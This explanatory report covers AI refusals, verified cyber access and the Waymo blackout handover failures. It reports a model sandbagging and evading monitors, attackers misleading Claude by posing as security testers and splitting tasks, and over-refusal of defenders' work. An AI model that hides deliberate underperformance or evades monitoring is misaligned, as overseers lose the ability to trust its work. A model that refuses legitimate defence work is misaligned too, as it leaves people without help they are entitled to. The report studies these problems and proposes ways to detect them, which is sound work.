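The reason a model gives for refusing affects how the refusal comes across, even when the request is harmful. In Li and colleagues' test, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. An appeal to ethics places the fault with the user, while an appeal to the rules places it with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic models have almost stopped apologising when they refuse. Those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0–4% for those from early 2026. The researchers worry that moral criticism may shame or provoke users, especially those in distress, but they analysed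 only the models' replies, not how users felt.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured users' reactions to abstentions, not to refusals of harmful requests. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared AI replies. Some replies were correct and others invented. Depending on the group, none, two or four were abstentions, with or without a short reason such as "I found conflicting information". Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

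People liked correct answers best, then invented answers, and refusals least, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When the system refused in two of its 18 replies, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused in four, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Refusing some questions did not make people rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

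A developer that trains a model on satisfaction ratings could therefore push it towards inventing answers, and a fire agency that judged its chatbot by user ratings would have the same problem. But nothing depended on the answers in this experiment. People choosing a road out of a canyon to escape a fire might be more grateful for an honest refusal, at least once they knew that the alternative was an invented answer.

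### Refusals that nobody can see

A model can also decline a task by doing it badly without saying so. In September 2026, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* described tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes avoided detection by underperforming on purpose. Its written reasoning was also substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* notes that the evidence on evading monitors came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. The results show that a model can hide poor work, but not how often one would do so uninstructed. The overview also notes that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

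A hidden refusal might show up in ordinary work as a lower success rate. Suppose a model completes 16% of a set of hard coding tasks when its instructions describe them as research into making models more capable, but only 10% of matched tasks when its instructions describe them as safety research. Because the tasks are matched, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The model may be holding back on work that conflicts with its training, such as teaching other models to evade monitors.

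Even if a model could reasonably decline such work, it should not hide the refusal. A researcher who gets an open refusal can argue, change the task or use another model, but one who gets a poor result may conclude that the idea doesn't work. Similarly, a county planner who received a deliberately thin evacuation plan would have no reason to look for a better one. The calculations in the previous section also depend on whether the user can see the refusal, because giving no answer does much more harm when the user doesn't know that they haven't had one.

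A requirement could read: "When the system declines all or part of a task, or deliberately reduces its effort, it shall state this in its reply." For software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the statement should also appear in the record of the work. A hidden refusal looks like an honest failure, so testers cannot check this requirement by reading replies alone. They have to give the system matched tasks with different stated purposes and look for an unexplained gap in performance. They would need roughly 490 independent items for each stated purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the invented one (10% against 16%) at the usual 5% significance level.

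Open refusals can help attackers find a system's limits, which is a good reason to sometimes withhold the explanation but a much weaker reason to hide the refusal itself. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information, and a precise reason may show an attacker which words to change. But if a system hides its refusal by giving a useless answer, an attacker can usually discover this by trying the answer, while an honest user may rely on it.

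### What a usable refusal contains

A refusal is usable if the system says what it is declining to do, gives a reason where that is safe, and points the user to another source of help. For example, a fire chatbot might reply that it can't confirm which roads are open because its traffic data is two hours old, then repeat the route in the sheriff's current order and give the county's emergency number.

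The first part should be specific. "I can't help with that" leaves the resident unsure whether the chatbot is declining to discuss this road, all roads or the whole fire. The reason should be accurate and brief, without lecturing. OpenAI tells its models never to be preachy, and prefers "I can't write explicit sexual content" to "I won't engage with content like that". When a reason would reveal something dangerous or confidential, the system can leave it out and still make clear that it is declining.

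The third part matters most in an emergency. The reply itself should contain the alternative, because an offer to help with something else makes the user send another message. If a filter blocks the exchange, the main model can't supply any of this, and the deployer has to write the message in advance. An agency could replace a bare error code with a notice that the system has blocked the question and a phone number that someone answers.

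One finding on training conflicts with making refusals clear. Kim and Kim got the fewest false refusals by training on examples that never say outright that the model is declining. In reply to the question about blowing up a house, their model warned that this was illegal and dangerous, and the user had to infer the refusal. Their second-best option, moving the stock refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end, may be more practical for developers. It kept the refusal explicit and raised the share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered from about 40% to between 54% and 60%.

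## Refusals that depend on the user and the setting

Even a clearly worded refusal is a mistake if the user had a good reason to ask, and the request often doesn't show whether they did. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works, meaning the technique that lets malicious software survive a restart. An analyst cleaning an infected computer would ask this, and so would someone writing the software. To tell them apart, the model needs information from outside the request, which can come from the user's own claims, the deployer's instructions, an identity check, or a separate model or access tier.

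### How context reaches the model

Attackers can claim the same identities as legitimate users. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, according to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*. The attackers posed as cybersecurity staff running a test and split the operation into small tasks to hide its overall purpose from the model. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a novice who claimed to belong to a red team, a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Claude refused only when the novice went after the accounts of one person and their family, because authorised red teams don't target individuals.

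If models distrust claims of authorisation, they will refuse some honest users. Campbell and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of defensive requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing the mention from the same requests cut refusals to 13.7%. The percentages imply that only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorisation, so the estimates are rough.

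The models may be right to be suspicious of users who say they have permission. Suppose that 990 defenders and 10 attackers ask the same question, and that 6% of the defenders and 60% of the attackers say they have permission. About 59 defenders and 6 attackers make the claim, so attackers are 1% of everyone who asks but 9% of those who claim permission. A model that refused everyone who made the claim would still turn away about ten defenders for every attacker.

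A deployer's instructions carry more weight than a user's. Users can't normally write deployer instructions, because the application labels each message as coming from the deployer or the user. This stops a hospital chatbot's users from posing as the hospital, but an attacker can still open a developer account and write that the model works for a security team. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec that a model accessed through a developer account can't know whether there is a separate end user. Honest people who use a general chatbot, by contrast, have no deployer to vouch for them.

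An identity check is harder to fake, though a forged or borrowed document can defeat it. A genuine document shows who someone is but not what they will do. OpenAI says in its application form for organisations that it does not expect such checks to prevent all misuse.

An access tier sets what the model will do for a user based on the result of the check, so the model no longer has to judge the user's story. Attackers can still steal the user's account. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"* reported that in October 2026, intruders at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, stole customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. Such a key identifies an account to the provider, and whoever holds it may also get the owner's level of access.

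### Refusals in cyber defence

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff sent the attack log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it usually takes.

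The intrusion came from OpenAI's own software. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with their refusals reduced, so the attacking models had fewer restrictions than the commercial models the defenders tried first. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but it did not argue against safeguards on commercial models. Its advice is a sensible fallback for organisations with the hardware and staff to follow it.

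OpenCode had the same problem. SBS reported that models helped its staff at first but began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious.

Campbell and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, ranging from 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures count vague, generic advice as refusal. The rate reached 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening (closing off a system's weak points). The models refused no requests for log analysis. After two more years of model releases, commercial safeguards blocked that task for Hugging Face.

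Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. However, a predictor that used only these words and mentions of authorisation ranked a refused request above an answered one just 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor based on the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. Defenders' questions resemble attackers' questions, so defenders can't solve the problem by avoiding a few words, and a software agent may not get the chance to rephrase.

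Newer models still have this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Bianco argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that these restrictions hamper the response to attacks in progress. A safe completion that describes a flaw but leaves out the attack may not help much. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that researchers often have to reproduce an attack to find out whether a flaw is dangerous.

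### Verified access

OpenAI started its cyber access programme in February 2026 with the announcement *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, OpenAI was widening access while Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies now offer tiered access. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels.

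| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of patches, on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research, including on specialised Cyber models |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of vulnerabilities |
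| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems and development of exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each applicant with the US government. Even two days is slow for a company under attack, so defenders need to apply beforehand.

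Honest users also give up money and privacy. An individual who wants Daybreak needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Anthropic asks individuals for photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. By default, it also retains data from its programme to watch for misuse, which may deter a company whose attack logs contain passwords. Neither programme automatically covers work for clients, so security firms have to seek separate approval.

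The checks are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts after a fault in its verification process, and asked those users to apply again. Its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told an applicant that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI has since allowed retries in some cases.

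The clearest published result comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which describes an internal test of advanced requests such as building a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

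For GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model but not the refusals it had learned in training. The half-point gain suggests that nearly all the refusals in this test came from training. The test is weak evidence of Blue's value for everyday defence, because it consists of the requests Red is meant to handle. It also measures how often a model complies, not whether the right people get the help. One sample prompt is a request for a tool to bypass the protection on a Mac's stored passwords, with no sign of permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, so the safeguard in such a case is OpenAI's check on the user.

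Both companies warn approved users to still expect some refusals, and InternetUA reports complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal another. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue.

### Refusals in military use

Soldiers' ordinary work involves questions about violence and weapons. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 1.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused outright most often, on 98.2% of questions. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, more than the older GPT-4.1, which refused 87.3%. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and deflected another 12.8% by giving a generic reply or changing the subject.

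A soldier would not meet refusals at these rates in a normal day's work, because FitzGerald and colleagues asked for questions that were realistic and common but also likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so benefits if general ones look unsuitable. Outright refusals were rare on the multiple-choice questions in *ARMOR 2025*. However, FitzGerald and colleagues may have missed some deflections, because they examined a reply more closely only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I can't".

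Training on military material alone did not solve the problem. One of EdgeRunner's own models, tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97.0% for the OpenAI model it was built on. Answering everything would not be a solution either, since a member of an armed group could ask many of the same questions. Verified access could help, as it does in cyber defence, but a developer may be wary of the customers themselves. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

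### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon dispute

For a weapon, refusing to continue can mean holding fire. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. If it has lost contact with the operator, it can comply only by ending the engagement. Ending it protects people near a wrongly identified target but could endanger a crew that the weapon was defending.

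The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain systems before development and again before fielding.

Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

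Courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

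### Who should set the limits

The courts were deciding whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic, not whether a developer should limit what a government does with its model.

The main argument for leaving the decision to an elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a government and courts can review its actions, but nobody elects a software company. The military also knows the target, the rules of engagement and the other safeguards in place, while the model has only the information it is given. A commander can't plan around a refusal that may change with the supplier's next update. Similar reasoning applies to a hospital or fire agency that answers for its own decisions. OpenAI gives a related reason for keeping few fixed rules. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at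 a very broad level".

One argument for letting the developer set limits is that a lawful use may still be seriously harmful. Surveillance laws may date from a time when nobody could search millions of people's records cheaply, and voters can't judge a secret programme. The developer may also know that its model makes too many errors to choose targets. Companies can normally decline work, and the government can buy from someone else. Buying elsewhere is harder if only a few companies make models good enough for the job, or if they all set the same limits.

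Much of the disagreement depends on whether other checks work. If courts and legislators can see how the military uses a model and can stop abuses, a developer's fixed refusal adds little protection and takes a decision away from accountable people. If they can't, the refusal may be one of the few checks left. Even then, it works only if the model can detect the larger operation it is being used for, and a request to summarise one person's phone records looks the same whether the software sends one such request or a million.

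### Adjustable and fixed refusals

| Refusal or limit | Who can adjust it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary defaults, such as tone and format | The deployer or the user |
| Malware analysis and incident response | The developer, for verified people and organisations |
| Exploit development and authorised attacks | The developer, for approved organisations |
| Attacks that test power grids or interbank transfers | Anthropic, after a review with the US government |
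| A weapon's limits of time and area | The commander and operators, though the weapon must always stop or ask if it can't keep to them |
| Use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Disputed between Anthropic and the US government |
| Extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data | Nobody, in any of Anthropic's cyber tiers |
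| War crimes, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance | Nobody, under the red lines in OpenAI's Model Spec |

When a developer has approved an organisation, its administrators usually decide which staff get the extra access. Users can't lift these restrictions by explaining their reasons, however good.

In cyber security, the adjustable refusals mostly concern techniques, while the fixed ones concern purposes and effects. OpenAI lets an approved researcher develop an exploit but forbids using it on a system without permission. A model can enforce such a ban only when the user's purpose is apparent, as it was when the novice hacker chose a family as a target. Otherwise, the developer has to catch the misuse by monitoring accounts, possibly after the damage has begun.

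## Handing decisions to a human operator

A system that hands over a decision, unlike one that refuses a request, still has to reach someone who can decide, tell them what they need to know, and behave safely until they reply. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disrupted this process for hundreds of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo and the city later filed separate accounts with the state regulator, and together these show where the handovers failed.

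### The steps of a handover

A handover has five steps:

1. The system detects a trigger.
2. It chooses a recipient.
3. It sends the recipient enough context to decide.
4. It waits.
5. It acts on the reply, or on the lack of one.

A system can hand decisions to an operator too rarely or too often. A driverless vehicle that doesn't recognise an emergency scene won't alert an operator. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, described a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, sometimes by driving straight into active emergency scenes. In a letter to developers, NHTSA called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they are rare edge cases. If the trigger for alerting an operator is too sensitive, operators spend their time on cases the system could have handled.

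A human operator who is handed a decision needs both the authority and the means to act on it. Waymo's remote assistants advise a vehicle but don't drive it, so if it breaks down in front of a fire engine, they can't help much and someone has to go there. Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that California law did not require companies to send anyone, which could leave the job to local emergency crews.

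Context matters because the operator sees only what the system sends. A picture of a dark traffic light is enough to judge whether the junction is clear, but it doesn't show that an ambulance is waiting behind the self-driving vehicle. The operator also needs to know how long the vehicle has been standing there and whether other vehicles nearby are sending the same request.

The wait for an operator includes the time they take to understand the scene. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 130 metres in ten seconds, so a moving vehicle can't rely on an operator taking control in time. Officials in Austin and San Francisco complained that first responders could wait up to three minutes just to speak to someone, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on an article in Wired.

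When the operator does reply, they may have approved the system's proposal without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. If a vehicle is right to proceed in 99 of every 100 requests, an operator who always says yes will be right 99% of the time, so their record will look excellent even if they check nothing. A long queue makes this more tempting because approving a request is faster than checking it. The deployer can test for automation bias by mixing in recorded scenes where the right answer is no.

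The system may also reject the operator's reply. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated soon after the blackout that the vehicles might have rejected all of the human assistants' recommendations. Waymo attributed the jams to a backlog of requests.

Workload affects several of these steps. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless vehicles, summarises a study by Bogg and Birrell of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. People did best with five and could handle a temporary surge of up to nine. Beyond that, their performance dropped and they missed cases that needed intervention. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and take over unnecessarily. The study covered people who watch vehicles continuously, so the same numbers may not apply to Waymo's assistants, who answer requests.

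### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a vehicle first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first public account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

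The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA submitted on 13 February on behalf of the city's emergency management, fire and police departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo vehicle so that other crews can get in |
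| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which meets a disabled Waymo vehicle on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call the hotline to have that vehicle moved |
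| 5:32 pm | The city sends firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and tells driverless vehicle companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo vehicle that is blocking Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service, while city staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless vehicles reach their peak |

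The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, about five minutes each on average. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. The city believes dispatchers spent most of that time waiting, though it can't document this in detail. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The blackout was unusually large, but Waymo already had a warning that emergency staff might not be able to reach it.

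### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo counted stops from its fleet's data, while the city counted incidents that somebody had reported.

| | Waymo | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | 42 separate incidents, compared with six the Saturday before |
| Period | Noon to 11 pm | 2 pm to midnight |
| Sources | Data from the 829 vehicles that were in the affected area at some point | Calls to 311 and 911, and reports from fire officials and transit operators |
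| Vehicles moved by first responders | Two known cases | At least four incidents |
| Hard to measure | The effect on emergency crews | How long each vehicle stood still, and incidents that nobody reported |

Waymo's total covers stops in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help, but the company warns that only a manual review could confirm whether each vehicle needed it. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. The total may also count the same vehicle several times, because it includes every stop. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area.

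In more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, whether it had waited three minutes or forty. That leaves at most 64 stops in which someone had to retrieve the vehicle, and the figure given at a city hearing in March 2026 was 63 or more. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, and the city did not get the detailed records because Waymo claimed they were confidential.

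San Francisco's figures have different weaknesses. Its staff had little time to record each obstruction because they were handling 3,978 emergency calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless vehicles. Waymo vehicles blocked city transit vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes, but transit controllers recalled more cases than they had written down. The city also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the vehicles' effects from those of the blackout.

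Waymo told the regulator that its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours. Firefighters had to move one of the vehicles at 2:20 pm, though it may have stopped for another reason. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides prevents new trips but doesn't move a vehicle that is already stuck. Vehicles returning to a depot may also still have to cross junctions where the signals are dark.

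### Why the operators fell behind

Vehicles' requests for help are usually spread out because they have unrelated causes, but a blackout can lead many vehicles to send requests at once. Waymo has not disclosed how many operators it had for its fleet that day, so the example here uses invented numbers to show how quickly a queue can form.

Twenty operators who each take 30 seconds to answer a vehicle's request can clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and 300 vehicles are waiting after 15 minutes. The next vehicle to send a request would wait seven and a half minutes. Even if requests then fell to 30 a minute, the operators would need another half hour to clear the backlog.

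| Invented case | Requests per minute | Operators can clear | Waiting after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 operators, 30 seconds per request | 60 | 40 | 300 |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 60 | 27 | 500 |
| 15 extra operators | 60 | 70 | Few |
| Vehicles ask half as often | 30 | 40 | Few |

This calculation holds only early on, because a stopped vehicle makes no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 600 vehicles, and each moving vehicle asks for help once every ten minutes on average. That gives 60 requests a minute at the start, but the rate falls as vehicles stop. About 155 vehicles would be waiting after 15 minutes, and the queue would level off at 200, when the 400 vehicles still moving make requests only as fast as the operators can clear them. The queue would then look stable to the operators, although a third of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

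The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images from the blackout. If operators answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear the fifth vehicle in a line while it is still stuck behind the first. Smith suggests companies may have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if their software treats each one as independent. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that these can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

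Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to first responders who called the hotline, as well as to its vehicles. The city therefore lost its main means of reporting blocked roads when Waymo's vehicles were blocking the most roads.

### Changes by Waymo and requests from the city

Waymo now has an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its vehicles more context, so they send fewer confirmation requests. At the hearing, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a new system for prioritizing problems.

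In the invented example, marking a blackout would have much the same effect as the last row of the table. It would help less with a surge that had another cause, such as an earthquake that blocks streets without cutting the power. The triage system and the hotline training apply more generally, but Waymo would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, to address in its current rulemaking. San Francisco asked the Commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to work with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads. It wants companies to:

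- write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and consult local agencies on the drafts;
- give local authorities the number, duration and location of stops on request;
- test the plans with public agencies, on paper and, where an agency asks, on the road;
- update the plans when their fleets or service areas grow.

The city also asked the Commission to reject claims that data on stops is confidential. It argued that it has to prepare for larger fleets and emergencies, and that this matters more than determining exactly how much harm the vehicles did in December.

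In May 2026, California Public Utilities Commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and on 14 August they approved an expansion of its service. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as a reason to fear blocked streets and trolley tracks. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) treats these concerns as outside the scope of the approval, because road safety is the DMV's job and broader policy belongs in the rulemaking. A company could therefore expand before the Commission had decided what its emergency plans must contain.

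### California's rules since July 2026

California passed a law on emergency access to driverless vehicles in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, companies must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have up-to-date information on all the company's vehicles on the road. They must also be able to immobilise a vehicle, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Each vehicle, except heavy commercial vehicles, must have a two-way voice link with the same 30-second limit.

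Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so, but the law sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave. An earlier draft of the DMV's rules, which appears in California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), banned vehicles from operating in the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV replaced the ban with a duty to issue directions after critics objected that the ban went beyond the law.

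The DMV still expects vehicles to obey the directions. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that companies may face permit restrictions or suspension if their vehicles enter a closed area or fail to leave. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

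If these rules had applied in December, they would have prohibited the long waits on the hotline. They would have helped less at the fire near Grant Avenue, where the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32 pm. A company can direct its fleet within two minutes and still have a vehicle waiting for an operator or stuck behind another vehicle.

Three days after the law took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several driverless vehicles stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning and a geofence, and removing some of them took three to four hours because tow trucks couldn't get through. Some vehicles ran out of battery. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*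 (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, describes a line of robotaxis that sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said its roadside team had worked quickly.

The Fourth of July was a poor test of the new deadlines. The geofence CBS News described was part of the event's traffic plan, not an emergency order of the kind that starts the two-minute clock. The slow removals happened after vehicles had already broken down, and answering the phone quickly would not have got a tow truck through the crowd. The evening does show that a geofence and a roadside team can both fail to keep streets clear.

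The mayor then asked the state to make companies prevent disabled vehicles from blocking lanes, share live data with cities, and prove through testing that their vehicles can handle large events. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reported on a federal bill that would require a 24-hour hotline and geofencing nationwide. The DMV later barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), so it is willing to restrict a large operator, at least over how its vehicles drive.

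A second California law, SB 1246, will add penalties from 1 July 2028 for vehicles that block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The journalist Mariella Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the law also covers local technicians, notice to cities when a whole system fails, and reports on response times. The response-time reports should make it easier to judge whether companies meet their deadlines.

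### Surge capacity

A deployer has to plan for the largest number of requests that a single cause could produce. The June 2026 version of SB 1246 would have required one remote assistant for every five passenger vehicles. According to the Assembly committee, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles would have been running at once.

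Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* makes the fair objection that fixed ratios ignore how often vehicles ask for help. If all 3,000 vehicles were running, each asked once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the work would fully occupy 25 assistants, so 70 would be plenty. If a common cause made each vehicle ask every ten minutes, the work would fully occupy 150 assistants, and 70 would be far too few.

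A better requirement would set a maximum wait under a stated surge. It could read, "When half the vehicles in a city request assistance within ten minutes, operators shall answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds." For the 829 vehicles in the blackout, this would mean about 41 requests a minute, which would require at least 21 operators with no other work. The company could meet the requirement by hiring staff, reducing unnecessary requests, or letting one operator answer the same question for many vehicles. The last option is efficient but risky, because one careless approval would affect every vehicle that had asked.

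Communications need spare capacity too. CalMatters' digest of SB 1246 describes a duty to support the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. A company could meet that duty and still have too few people to answer.

### A default when nobody answers

Every request needs a time limit and a set action for when it expires. In December, the vehicles' default was to keep waiting, which is reasonable for a few seconds but not for half an hour in a junction. A vehicle at a dark traffic signal could instead treat the junction as a four-way stop, proceeding if its own checks found the way clear and pulling over if not.

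Proceeding without confirmation removes a safeguard in unusual conditions, when the vehicle may be more likely to make a mistake. But a long queue makes handing over more disruptive, and under the earlier comparison of that disruption with the harm from errors, this justifies accepting a somewhat higher chance of error, unless errors have also become more harmful. The deployer should decide in advance whether vehicles may proceed without confirmation, and test that decision, since operators with hundreds of requests waiting have no time to do so.

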